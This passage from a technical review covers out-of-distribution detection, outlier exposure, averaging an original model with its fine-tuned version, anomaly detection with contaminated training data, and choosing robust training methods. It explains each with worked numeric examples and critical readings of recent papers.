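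Even when a network has learned a useful feature, many irrelevant ones can hide it. Suppose a network has 500 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 on familiar images, and unfamiliar images differ only by an average shift of 3 in one feature. Distance in that feature alone separates them from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.97. Distance over all 500 features gives about 0.58, because random variation in the other 499 obscures the shift. In tests on ImageNet, Li and colleagues raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average by choosing the most useful combinations of features, but they needed the unfamiliar images to make that choice. The best combination for one collection of unfamiliar images worked worse on others.

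Measuring uncertainty due to lack of data does not solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar data either. With unlimited photographs of cats and dogs, a model would have no such uncertainty about how to tell them apart, but it could still be shown a bicycle. As Li and colleagues increased the amount of familiar training data for a classifier that estimates this uncertainty, it got worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

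An alternative is to model the familiar data directly and refuse inputs that are improbable under that model, but this ignores the source of the unfamiliar data, which also affects how likely an input is to be unfamiliar. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar values follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar values one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data ranks values by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A very poor model, centred far below 0, ranks higher values as less familiar and achieves 0.92. It does better only because the unfamiliar values in this example tend to be higher than the familiar ones.

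### How far the criticism goes

Li and colleagues call the use of such classifiers for OOD detection "a wholly misspecified enterprise". Their examples show that no score of this kind can be reliable for every unfamiliar input. An unreliable detector can still be useful, because a system that refuses half of the unfamiliar images makes fewer mistakes than one that refuses none, provided it does not refuse too many familiar ones. The largest network in their tests, pretrained on a very large set of internet images, accepted 45% of one difficult collection of unfamiliar images when they used its highest raw score. A small network trained only on ImageNet accepted 85%.

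Some of the errors in their tests may also be reasonable behaviour. If a photograph shows both a cat and a dog, refusing it counts as a mistake in OOD detection but may be right in selective classification, where the aim is to avoid wrong answers. Similarly, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from a collection based on image captions. The task and its three answers are the same for those pairs, so the model may well have been right to accept many of them.

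The most direct way to prepare for unfamiliar data is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like the known classes. Li and colleagues conclude that this approach works only if the examples of the extra class resemble the unfamiliar inputs the network will receive.

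*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) reports a more encouraging test with photographs of apple leaves. Shah trained a classifier on four leaf diseases and healthy leaves, with 1,600 varied ImageNet images as the extra class. It separated leaves almost perfectly from cars, textures and flowers, none of which were in the training collections, and averaged 94.4% accuracy over the five leaf classes, compared with 93.4% for the ordinary classifier. Apple leaves are a narrow subject, so varied outliers can teach a network what an apple leaf does not look like. Keyboards and porcupines have much less in common, and two extra kinds of object cover little of what else might appear.

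### Methods that aim to keep accuracy

Several methods from 2026 change outlier exposure to improve detection without reducing accuracy on familiar data. Wan and colleagues argue that equal probabilities are a poor target because they ignore how closely an outlier resembles each familiar class. A school bus, for example, is neither a truck nor a cat, but it is more like a truck. Their method divides the network's scores on an outlier by a temperature T and uses the resulting probabilities as the target. If the scores for truck, dog and cat are 4, 1 and 0, the network gives "truck" a probability of 94%. With T = 4, the target for "truck" is 54%, compared with 33% under equal probabilities. Training adjusts T along with the network, and a separate term in the loss pushes the softened probabilities towards equality.

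Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, work with the network's features instead of its probabilities. They learn one small set of directions that describes the features of familiar images and another that describes the features of outliers. The score for a new image is

S = (error when rebuilding its features from the outlier directions) − (error when rebuilding them from the familiar directions)

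so a high score means that the familiar directions describe the image better. If an image has features (0.8, 0.6), with the first axis as the familiar direction and the second as the outlier direction, the squared errors are 0.64 and 0.36, and the score is 0.28.

Shinohara and Aizawa (2026), in *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, combine copies of a network saved at different times during training. Because earlier research had linked overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs to the strongest single pattern in a layer's weights, they adjust this pattern in the final layer separately from the other weights. They train on only familiar images to set how much of the pattern to keep.

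The next table gives each system's accuracy on familiar images and then the share of unfamiliar images it accepted. The shares are averages over several test collections, which differ between the studies. ImageNet-200 is a version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Method and familiar data | No outliers | Plain outlier exposure | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softened targets, CIFAR-10 | 95.1%, 39.9% | 94.6%, 16.5% | 94.8%, 14.0% |
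| Softened targets, CIFAR-100 | 77.3%, 56.8% | 76.8%, 42.8% | 76.9%, 38.1% |
| Softened targets, ImageNet-200 | 86.4%, 45.1% | 85.8%, 43.9% | 86.5%, 42.0% |
| Two sets of directions, CIFAR-10 | 94.8%, 52.2% | 94.5%, 13.8% | 94.7%, 4.4% |
| Two sets of directions, ImageNet | 68.7%, 75.2% | 75.9%, 61.9% | 75.7%, 36.3% |
| Weight correction with outliers, CIFAR-100 | 73.9%, 85.5% | 73.9%, 82.1% | 72.7%, 77.1% |

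On CIFAR-10, the softened targets recover less than half of the small accuracy loss from plain exposure, and this gain is no larger than the variation between runs. The recovery is clearer on ImageNet-200. But T2FNorm, which uses no outliers, had the same accuracy there and accepted only 40.5% of unfamiliar images, so outliers may not be worth using on that dataset.

The method of Shen and colleagues has the largest gains in detection. ImageNet accuracy also rose from 68.7% to 75.7%, but this is not good evidence that the method helps classification, because the network received four extra passes of training and plain exposure raised accuracy just as much. In a harder test with familiar images and outliers from the same source, the method accepted fewer unfamiliar images than plain exposure at the chosen threshold (63.6% compared with 69.2%), but its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks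 the images overall, fell from 85.8% to 80.8%.

Shen and colleagues also tested a version that leaves the network unchanged and learns only the two sets of directions. On ImageNet it accepted 46.8% of unfamiliar images, more than the full version but fewer than plain exposure. This version cannot change any predicted class, so it avoids the loss of accuracy on changed images that Li and colleagues found. The only remaining risk for a changed image, such as a dog in fog, is that the system rejects it.

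Shinohara and Aizawa found that weight correction reduced accuracy on familiar images when combined with outlier exposure. Without outliers, it raised accuracy from 73.9% to 75.0% and, when confidence scores were used, reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar from 85.5% to 82.1%. With a score based on feature distance, however, the corrected network accepted 86.3% of house-number images, compared with 77.2% for the ordinary network. The paper reports the same accuracy for fine-tuning with and without outliers, 73.94%. If that is one result used twice, the effect of plain outlier exposure on accuracy in this experiment is unknown.

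Shah's apple-leaf tests show a clearer trade. The ordinary classifier was more confident on flowers than on leaves, and at the usual threshold it accepted every flower. Plain outlier exposure left accuracy almost unchanged, at 93.6%, but still accepted 85% of flowers. Energy fine-tuning reduced this to 21% and lowered accuracy to 92.3%. It uses the overall size of the class scores, defined as

E = −log Σₖ exp(scoreₖ)

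and trains the network to give familiar images low energy and outliers high energy. Scores of 3 and 1 and scores of 5 and 3, which give the same probabilities, have energies of −3.1 and −5.1, so energy can register a difference that probabilities miss. Shah describes accuracy as preserved, which is a generous description of a fall of 1.1 points, but a grower who often photographs flowers by mistake would probably accept it.

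Other methods try to keep the two tasks apart. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue in *BootOOD* that making a classifier accommodate many kinds of outlier can reduce its accuracy. They create artificial outliers by mixing the features of different classes, and use a small separate part of the network to recognise them. They report that accuracy on familiar data stays the same or improves. SCONE, a method that Shah describes, addresses the dog in fog more directly. Its training data include changed images of known classes as well as images of new classes, and it sets a margin to stop the system from rejecting degraded but valid images. The accuracy figures in the table are all for unchanged images, so they cannot show whether the newer methods avoid the larger loss.

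### Does higher accuracy on familiar data carry over?

Models that are more accurate on familiar data are often more accurate on changed data too. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Miller and colleagues that found a strong linear relationship between the two accuracies. This suggests that a developer who wants accuracy on changed data can focus on accuracy on familiar data, which is much easier to measure.

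But a relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data across many models does not guarantee that a particular change in training will improve both. Outlier exposure can lower accuracy on changed images far more than on familiar ones. Training with Gaussian noise raises accuracy under some kinds of shift and lowers it under others. Both methods change which features the model relies on, and their effect on accuracy under shift depends on how the shift affects those features.

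Detecting unfamiliar images follows a similar pattern. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally better at it. Above about 75% accuracy, however, networks with similar accuracy differed more in how well they detected images of new classes. The best had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the "unfamiliar" images came. Some of their advantage therefore came from having seen similar images before, which a developer cannot count on when inputs are unlike the pretraining data.

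### How fine-tuning can reduce robustness

A model pretrained on varied data may have learned features that work in many conditions. Fine-tuning on a narrower dataset favors the features that work best on that dataset, even if they fail elsewhere.

Suppose a model tells dogs from cats using a weighted sum of two measurements, one of the animal's shape and one of the background. In the fine-tuning data, dogs are mostly outdoors and cats mostly indoors. Both measurements average +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1 for shape and 0.5 for background. The original model gives shape a weight of 1 and background a weight of 0, and is right 84.1% of the time. The best weights for the fine-tuning data are 1 for shape and 4 for background, which raise accuracy to 98.7%. Background gets the larger weight because its measurement has a quarter of the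 variance of the shape measurement.

Now suppose someone photographs both animals in a studio, where the background measurement averages zero for both classes. The original model is still right 84.1% of the time, but the fine-tuned model's accuracy falls to 67.3%. Although its weight on shape has not changed, the errors in the background measurement, multiplied by 4, now outweigh the information in the shape.

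### Averaging the original and fine-tuned models

One remedy is to average the parameters of the two models:

θ(mixed) = (1 − a) · θ(original) + a · θ(fine-tuned)

where a is between 0 and 1. The result is a single model of the same size, so it takes no longer to run. In the example, averaging leaves the weight on shape at 1 and gives the background a weight of 4a.

| Share of the fine-tuned model, a | Accuracy on fine-tuning data | Accuracy in the studio |
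|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.25 | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| 0.5 | 98.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.75 | 98.7% | 71.0% |
| 1 | 98.7% | 67.3% |

An equal mixture loses 0.4 points of accuracy on the fine-tuning data and gains 8.7 points in the studio. The fine-tuned weights maximise accuracy on the fine-tuning data, and accuracy changes slowly near a maximum, so a step back towards the original model reduces it only slightly. The same step helps much more in the studio because the fine-tuned weights are far from the best ones there.

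In a deep network, averaging parameters is not the same as averaging predictions, and it can destroy what both models have learned. Consider a network with two hidden units that computes

v₁ · max(0, w₁x) + v₂ · max(0, w₂x)

With w₁ = v₁ = 1 and w₂ = v₂ = −1, the network outputs x. Swapping the two units doesn't change the output, but averaging the original and swapped networks sets all four parameters to zero, so the averaged network always outputs zero. Averaging a model with its fine-tuned version is less likely to cause this problem because fine-tuning starts from the original model's parameters, so each unit usually keeps roughly the same function. The risk grows as fine-tuning moves the parameters further from their original values.

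Experiments on related forms of averaging have had mixed results. *Model soups*, a 2022 paper by Wortsman and colleagues, reports that averaging several fine-tuned models improves accuracy without slowing the model down. Shinohara and Aizawa tested a standard method that learns how to combine saved copies from one training run. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 73.9% for fine-tuning alone, and with outlier exposure it was 69.9%. These results show that averaging can lower accuracy even when the copies come from the same run, but they are only indirect evidence about mixing an original model with its fine-tuned version, which Shinohara and Aizawa did not test.

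A developer may also lack the data needed to choose the right share of each model. A developer who tested the mixtures in the table only on the fine-tuning data would see no benefit from averaging and would keep the fine-tuned model. Choosing a lower share of the fine-tuned model requires photographs from the studio, or at least a reason to expect that the background will stop being informative.

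## How do anomaly detectors cope with anomalies in their training data?

An anomaly detector may learn to treat anomalies in its training data as normal. In one recent test, training on data with 1% anomalies halved the scores of some detectors and hardly affected others. Developers can remove suspected anomalies or train the detector to reject them. These methods recover much of the loss on many datasets, but several require an estimate of the share of anomalies in the data, and they can misclassify rare normal records as anomalies. The problem returns after deployment if the detector keeps learning from new data.

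### Learning what is normal

A detector learns one class, "normal", usually from unlabelled records, and gives each new record an anomaly score. Developers commonly assume that the training data contain only normal records. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, point out that medical images may already include cancers and payment records may include unnoticed fraud.

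One kind of detector draws a boundary around the normal records. In Deep SVDD, a network turns each record x into a list of features f(x), and training pulls these features towards a fixed centre c by minimising the average of

|f(x) − c|²

This squared distance is also the anomaly score.

Another kind of detector, the autoencoder, compresses each record into a few numbers and rebuilds the record from them. Its anomaly score is the error in the rebuilt record. An autoencoder trained only on normal records should rebuild similar records well and others badly.

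### How hidden anomalies become normal

Suppose a pump's pressure and flow normally rise and fall together, and a linear autoencoder compresses each record to one number. Its training data contain 990 normal records, which vary along this shared pattern with an average squared deviation of 1. The other 10 records come from a leak, in which pressure falls as flow rises, and lie 12 units from the centre in that direction. If the autoencoder keeps the normal pattern, the leak records add 10 × 12², or 1,440, to the total squared error. If it keeps the leak pattern, the normal records add only 990. Training minimizes this error, so the autoencoder learns the leak pattern and reconstructs the leak records perfectly. A larger network that could keep both patterns would reconstruct both well and also miss the leaks.

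Anomalies do more harm when they resemble one another. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (Patra and Ben Taieb, 2025) uses Huber's contamination model, in which the density of the training data is a weighted average of the normal and anomalous densities. Suppose normal readings have a standard deviation of 1, and 1% of the training data come from a recurring fault six units from the centre, with a standard deviation of 0.1. At the fault, the density of the training data is 0.04, about nine times the density three units from the centre. A detector that flags low densities will therefore treat the fault as less anomalous than a rare but normal reading at three units.

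### Limiting the share left outside

The one-class support vector machine (SVM) allows for some bad training records. With its most common measure of similarity, it is equivalent to drawing a ball of radius R around transformed versions of the records. For a given centre, it chooses R to minimise

R² + [1/(νn)] · Σᵢ max(0, dᵢ² − R²)

where dᵢ is the distance of record i from the centre, n is the number of records and ν is a setting between 0 and 1. Raising R² by a small amount adds that amount to the first term, but subtracts 1/(νn) times as much for each record still outside. Enlarging the ball is worthwhile while more than νn records are outside, so at the best radius at most a share ν of the training records is left out.

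With 1,000 training records and ν = 1%, at most 10 can lie outside the boundary. If 50 are anomalies, at least 40 of them end up inside. If ν is 5% and the data are clean, up to 50 normal records may be left out, and new records like them will trigger false alarms. Even with the right ν, the boundary may enclose a tight cluster of anomalies and leave out scattered normal records.

### Removing suspects

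Trimming removes the training records with the highest anomaly scores and retrains the detector on the rest. If 500 of 10,000 records are anomalies, a developer who assumes a rate of 2% removes 200 records and leaves at least 300 anomalies. One who assumes 10% removes 1,000 records, at least half of them normal. The normal records removed tend to be the most unusual ones, so the detector becomes more likely to raise false alarms on similar cases.

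Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, propose a way to trim without knowing the rate. Their method

1. trains an autoencoder for only ten passes;
2. measures after each pass how closely each rebuilt record matches the original;
3. calculates how erratically this match changes from pass to pass;
4. removes the records whose changes are unusual compared with the rest.

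They report that cleaning raised F1 by 11.2% on average. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of alerts that are real anomalies, and recall, the share of anomalies caught.

Masakuna and colleagues' method kept at least 90% of normal records, but when anomalies are rare, it can discard far more normal records than anomalies. With 100 anomalies among 10,000 records, it could discard 990 normal records to remove those 100. It also finds "anomalies" in clean data and works poorly when contamination is heavy. Masakuna and colleagues acknowledge that rare records may contain useful information, but their method treats all anomalies in the training data as harmful.

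Down-weighting suspect records is a gentler approach. Masakuna and colleagues describe a method called IAD that gives less weight to records with large reconstruction errors, much as a negative tilt does. IAD doesn't need the contamination rate, but it also reduces the influence of unusual normal records.

### Latent outlier exposure

Trimming discards anomalies that the detector could learn from. Outlier exposure trains classifiers to reject anomalies, using outliers that the developer supplies. Latent outlier exposure, a method from Qiu and colleagues, instead estimates which training records are anomalies and trains on them with a loss opposite to the one used for normal records.

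For Deep SVDD, let u be a record's squared distance from the centre. The normal loss is u, which pulls the record inwards, and the anomaly loss is 1/u, which pushes it outwards. For each batch, the method

1. calculates u − 1/u for every record;
2. labels the share α with the highest values as anomalous, where α is the assumed contamination rate, and the rest as normal;
3. updates the network with the anomaly loss on the first group and the normal loss on the second.

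The guesses can change as the network learns. After training, the detector uses only the normal loss as the score, because new anomalies may differ from those in the training data.

A softer version gives each suspected anomaly half of each loss. If the method wrongly suspects a normal record at u = 1, the hard version pushes it outwards as strongly as it should have pulled it inwards, while in the soft version the two forces cancel. At u = 4, the soft version still pulls a suspected record inwards, but with slightly less than half the normal force. With this loss, the soft version therefore affects distant suspected anomalies much like down-weighting.

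Qiu and colleagues tested how their method handles wrong guesses of the anomaly rate in the training data, using CIFAR-10 with one class as normal and the others as anomalies. When the guess was off by five percentage points, the hard version of the method lost at most 1.4 points of AUROC and still did better than ignoring the anomalies.

### Using a few labels

Developers who have a few confirmed anomalies, such as frauds that customers reported, can apply the anomaly loss to these records and the normal loss to the unlabelled ones. This doesn't require a contamination rate, but the labelled records may need extra weight. If 20 labelled frauds resemble 100 hidden ones at u = 1, each labelled fraud needs more than five times the weight of an unlabelled record to outweigh the hidden ones.

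Patra and Ben Taieb note that training with labelled anomalies is less effective when those anomalies do not represent the ones that occur in use.

When the training data is labelled, emphasising high losses can also make sense, because a missed anomaly is then a known mistake. Yıldırım and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a stream of labelled points, 10% of them outliers. A negative tilt reduced false alarms but missed about half the outliers, while a positive tilt caught more outliers but raised more false alarms.

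When a developer cannot retrain a detector, combining its score with other evidence can help. Patra and Ben Taieb add a second score, for example from a model that compares images with descriptions such as "missing wire". On MVTec, a set of product photographs, this raised the AUROC of one detector trained with 10% contamination from 70.5% to 86.5%. Most of the gain came from the second model, which scored 86.3% alone. On a set of house-number images, adding the second score lowered the AUROC of a different detector, which was stronger than the second model, from 64.3% to 58.2%.

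### Scores at different levels of contamination

The next table shows AUROC for a detector that Qiu and colleagues trained on product photographs and on surveillance video of a walkway. The percentages at the top are contamination rates. With clean training data, the detector scored 97.4% on the photographs.

| Treatment of anomalies | Photographs, 10% | Photographs, 20% | Video, 10% | Video, 20% | Video, 30% |
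|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 94.2% | 89.4% | 85.2% | 76.0% | 66.6% |
| Remove suspects | 95.3% | 93.2% | 82.7% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Latent outlier exposure, hard | 95.9% | 92.9% | 82.3% | 59.6% | 56.8% |
| Latent outlier exposure, soft | 95.4% | 93.6% | 86.8% | 79.2% | 71.5% |

On the photographs, every remedy recovered part of the loss. On the video, the hard version did much worse than ignoring the anomalies, probably because it trained the network to reject normal frames. The soft version is the safer choice here. Qiu and colleagues also report consistent gains on 30 tabular datasets, with some exceptions. With one detector on a tabular version of MNIST, ignoring the anomalies gave an F1 of 78.6%, compared with 71.8% for the hard version and 76.3% for the soft one.

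The choice of detector can matter more than the remedy. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained 11 detectors on normal data from a water-treatment testbed, then contaminated the training data in several ways, at levels from 1% to 10%. The table shows F1 scores for seven of the detectors.

| Detector | Clean training data | Worst result with contamination |
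|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for sequences | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Autoencoder for single records | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class SVM | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Adding randomly chosen attack records equal to 1% of the training data reduced F1 to 0.44 for the sequence autoencoder, 0.40 for the local outlier factor and 0.34 for nearest neighbours. The nearest-neighbour method scores a record by its distance to the fifth-closest training record, so five hidden records of the same attack can make that attack look normal, however large the training set. Scores fell less for methods that summarise the data as a whole. The stable detectors scored lower on clean data, so choosing the one-class SVM over the sequence autoencoder lowers F1 by 0.07 if the data are clean.

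The SVM's result also depended on labels. Its ν was 1%, so at the highest level of contamination most of the attack records in the training data must have been inside its boundary. But Ozbek and colleagues used clean, labelled validation data to choose a new alarm threshold for each detector, so the SVM only had to rank attacks above normal records. A developer without such labels could lose more accuracy.

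For time series, the contamination rate depends on whether you count single readings or windows of readings. If 1% of readings are anomalous and scattered at random, 26% of windows of 30 readings contain at least one anomaly. *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* (2026) reports that in one benchmark, about 74% of training windows were contaminated on average. A developer who sets α or ν from the share of anomalous readings may therefore choose a value that is far too low for a detector that works on windows.

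### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a bank screens a million transactions, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and can set its detector to one of two thresholds. The lower threshold catches 90% of frauds and flags 1% of legitimate transactions, while the higher one catches 70% and flags 0.2%.

| Result | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 900 | 700 |
| Frauds missed | 100 | 300 |
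| False alerts | 9,990 | 1,998 |
| Share of alerts that are frauds | 8.3% | 25.9% |

The lower threshold catches 200 more frauds but creates 8,192 more alerts, or about 41 for each extra fraud. If each alert costs $5 to handle, the lower threshold is worth using only if the extra frauds cost more than about $205 each on average.

That calculation depends on whose interests the bank counts. Investigators have to check false alerts, and customers may have legitimate payments blocked. This is likely to happen more often to customers with unusual spending, such as frequent travellers. When the system misses a fraud, the customer loses money unless the bank refunds it. A bank that ignores the inconvenience to its customers will set the threshold too low. In a water plant, operators deal with false alarms, while a missed attack could harm people who drink the water.

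A detector can score well on a benchmark but produce many false alerts where anomalies are rarer. At the lower threshold, the bank's detector has an F1 of 0.15. A detector with the same rates of detection and false alarms would have an F1 of 0.91 on the water-treatment data, where about 12% of records were attacks.

Contamination can also shift the threshold without changing the detector. A bank that wants 1% false alarms might choose the score that 1% of its past transactions exceed. If half of the transactions above that score are unnoticed frauds, the threshold gives only about 0.5% false alarms, and the bank misses more fraud than it would at the rate it intended.

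### When normal behaviour changes

What counts as normal can change after training. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) describes a factory where sensors age, light varies with the seasons and batches of material differ. A fixed detector may flag all of these changes, but one that continues to train on new data can learn to stop flagging them. It often trains only on records that it classifies as normal.

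Suppose a detector flags any reading more than 3 units from its current average, and after each unflagged reading moves the average a tenth of the way towards it. A worn bearing raises the daily reading by 0.1 each day. A detector with a fixed average would flag the fault on day 31. The moving average stays about 1 unit behind the reading, so this detector never flags the fault, even on day 100, when the reading is 10 units too high. If instead the operator deliberately changes a setting and the reading jumps by 5 units, the detector flags every reading from then on, because flagged readings don't move the average.

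Adding up small deviations from a fixed reference can reveal slow faults. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) simulates gradual wear, such as loss of lubricant, which at first looks almost the same as normal operation, and notes that cumulative methods suit this kind of fault. But deviations caused by legitimate drift would also add up, so someone still has to find out why the readings changed.

Sudden changes require learning from some flagged records. *CANDI* (Kim, Mok and colleagues, 2026) learns from those that resemble normal records that were previously difficult for the detector. Its tests set the threshold so that 0.5% of normal validation records exceeded it. On the water-treatment data, CANDI raised F1 from 0.291 without adaptation to 0.752, while an earlier method that learns only from records judged normal reached 0.711. On one set of server data, the earlier method raised F1 from 0.103 to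 0.662, while CANDI reached only 0.107.

How often something occurs is not enough to tell whether it is normal. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Park, Chiang and Milani, 2025) notes that a recurring anomaly can look like the start of a new normal pattern, while heavy summer rain may be rare over a year but normal in August. The paper's method keeps a list of normal patterns and switches each one on or off according to how often it has appeared recently. A fault that recurs often enough could still be mistaken for a new normal pattern.

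Even learning only from normal records does not always help. In *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough*, Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed autoencoder with two adaptive versions. One learned from records with low anomaly scores, as a deployed system could. The other used the benchmark's labels to learn only from normal records. They tested 180 cases, combining nine datasets, four training setups and five random starts. They counted a gain of more than half a percentage point in the area under the precision-recall curve as a clear improvement.

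The deployable version clearly improved detection in 27 cases, and the version with labels did so in 90. Some of the failures therefore came from choosing the wrong records, either by letting anomalies in or by leaving out unusual normal records. In the other 90 cases, neither version clearly improved detection. With labels, the average change ranged from a gain of 44.7 points on one dataset to a loss of 8.8 on another.

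The updates reduced the autoencoder's errors on the records it learned from, but detection depends on the difference in error between normal and anomalous records. If an update lowers the error on a normal record from 2 to 1 and the error on an anomaly from 3 to 0.9, the autoencoder rebuilds both better but now ranks the normal record as more anomalous.

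## How should a method be chosen and its cost measured?

A developer can choose a method by testing several on held-out data that contain the expected deviations, alongside an ERM model tuned just as carefully. The choice of held-out data can matter more than the list of candidates. In one experiment, researchers selected the best network from the same pool twice, using different held-out data. The network chosen on clean images had 24.0% error on corrupted images, while the one chosen on images with other kinds of corruption had 14.8%.

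### Three choices behind each method

Hanselle and colleagues, who ran that experiment, describe a robust method by three choices. The first is a reference distribution, which is either the training data or an altered version of them. The second is a set of distributions around the reference that the model should be ready for. The third is whether training assumes the worst or the best case in that set. Training then looks for

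min over θ of [worst or best case over Q in U(P)] of the average of ℓ(f(x; θ), y) under Q

where P is the reference distribution and U(P) is the set around it. ERM takes the training data as P and allows no deviation from them.

| Method | Reference | Deviations allowed | Case assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | Data with softened labels | None | – |
| Mixup | Blends of two examples | None | – |
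| Noise injection | Noisy copies of the data | None | – |
| Wasserstein DRO | Training data | Any distribution within a set distance | Worst |
| Group DRO | Training data | Other mixtures of the groups | Worst |
| Label relaxation | Training data | Labels that give other classes a small probability | Best |

Assuming the best case makes sense when the training data contain errors, because where the model disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong. Assuming the worst case makes sense when conditions may change after training. A single example with a high loss might be mislabelled or merely rare, so Hanselle and colleagues could not tell in advance which assumption to use. They tried both a positive tilt, which assumes the worst case, and a negative tilt, which assumes the best, and used validation data to choose between them. On CIFAR-10, the positive tilt did better in all 16 combinations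 that included a tilt. But they had added no wrong labels in that experiment, so the negative tilt had little to correct.

### When a second method adds nothing

In a linear model with squared error, as shown earlier, noise with variance s² adds s²|w|² to the loss. Mixup blends two examples in shares λ and 1 − λ. If the model's errors on them are r₁ and r₂, its error on the blend is λr₁ + (1 − λ)r₂. Squaring this and averaging over all pairs and shares gives

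Mixup loss = (1 − 2c) · ordinary loss + 2c · (mean error)²

where c is the average of λ(1 − λ). If the model can add a constant to all its predictions, its mean error is zero at the best fit. Mixup then only multiplies the ordinary loss by a constant, so the best fit stays the same.

Suppose λ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Then c is 1/6 and the constant is 2/3. Adding noise with variance 0.2 to the blended examples gives a loss of 2/3 of the ordinary loss plus 0.2|w|². Dividing by 2/3 gives the ordinary loss plus 0.3|w|², which is the loss for noise with variance 0.3 and no Mixup. A developer could therefore get the same model by dropping Mixup and increasing the noise. Hanselle and colleagues call such a combination redundant.

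In this setting, combining label smoothing with noise produces weights that neither method can produce alone. Smoothing with strength 0.1 multiplies every weight by 0.9. In the earlier example of a broad shape and a fine texture, noise with standard deviation 0.1 multiplied their weights by 0.99 and 0.5. Together the two methods multiply them by 0.89 and 0.45. Smoothing alone cannot match this result because it shrinks both weights equally. Noise alone cannot match it because it would need a variance of 0.12 to produce the 0.89 and 0.012 to produce the 0.45.

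Mixup is no longer redundant when the model is curved. For example, the model b + wx² fits the points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) exactly with b = 0 and w = 1. An equal blend of the two outer points lies at x = 0 with y = 1, where the curve predicts 0, so mixup pulls the fit away from the curve. A linear model has no such conflict, because blends of points on a straight line stay on the line.

Changing the loss has a similar effect. Suppose a quarter of the examples at x = −1 are positive, and three quarters of those at x = 1. A logistic curve fitted with cross-entropy gives a 63.4% chance of a positive at x = 0.5. Mixup's blended labels average 62.5% at that point, so training on them flattens the curve.

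In a neural network, only a test can show whether adding one method to another helps. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, adding label smoothing to Mixup did not lower the error (23.8% with Mixup alone, 24.2% with both). But adding it to the combination of Mixup and Wasserstein DRO lowered the error from 18.1% to 15.7%, a drop several times the usual variation between repeated runs.

### Results on images and preferences

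Hanselle and colleagues trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested it on 19 kinds of corruption in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital changes such as compression. They compared all 32 combinations of five methods and tried the same number of settings for each. Their version of Wasserstein DRO is a mild form of adversarial training with three gradient steps.

They chose the settings in three ways: using clean images, the three corruption groups not under test, or separate images from the group under test. The last way requires knowing the corruption in advance, so it mainly shows how much a perfect choice of validation data could achieve. The table gives error rates on the corrupted images.

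| Method | Chosen on clean images | Chosen on other corruptions | Chosen on the same corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25.1% | 25.1% | 25.1% |
| Noise injection | 25.0% | 22.4% | 20.9% |
| Mixup | 23.0% | 22.1% | 21.8% |
| Wasserstein DRO | 19.5% | 16.7% | 14.2% |
| Label smoothing | 25.8% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Tilt | 26.0% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Single method picked by validation | 24.4% | 16.7% | 14.0% |
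| Combination picked by validation | 24.0% | 14.8% | 12.2% |

When the researchers used clean images to choose both a single method and its settings, the error was 24.4%. Wasserstein DRO had 19.5% error with its settings chosen the same way, but its advantage did not appear on clean images.

The search favored combinations, because the best combination was chosen from about six times as many candidates as the best single method. But retraining suggests that the gain is real. Over five runs, all five methods together averaged 16.2% error, compared with 20.0% for Wasserstein DRO and 24.6% for ERM. Using more methods did not always help, and the lowest error came from a combination of three.

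The second experiment used human preferences between pairs of replies. Hanselle and colleagues trained a small reward model on judgements of helpfulness and tested it on judgements of harmlessness. ERM had 49.0% error, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they chose methods using half of the harmlessness data and tested on the other half, the best single method had 38.6% error and the best combination had 32.1%. When they chose using helpfulness data, the selected single method had 48.0% error and the selected combination had 47.4%, although noise injection alone would have had 38.8%. The 32.1% error therefore depended on having harmlessness data for selection, and it does not predict the error under a shift for which no data are available.

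The ranking also changes with the measure. On the preference data, with settings chosen on helpfulness judgements, noise injection had the lowest error but Mixup had the lowest calibration error (2.9 points, compared with 4.7). On CIFAR-10, Wasserstein DRO had lower error than Mixup under all three ways of choosing settings, but Mixup was better calibrated under two of them. Results also depend on the type of corruption. On average, adding Wasserstein DRO lowered error on 15 of the 19 types but raised it by 6.2 points for contrast changes and 2.6 points for fog. Training with Gaussian noise is also weak on contrast changes and fog.

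### What the appendices say about clean accuracy

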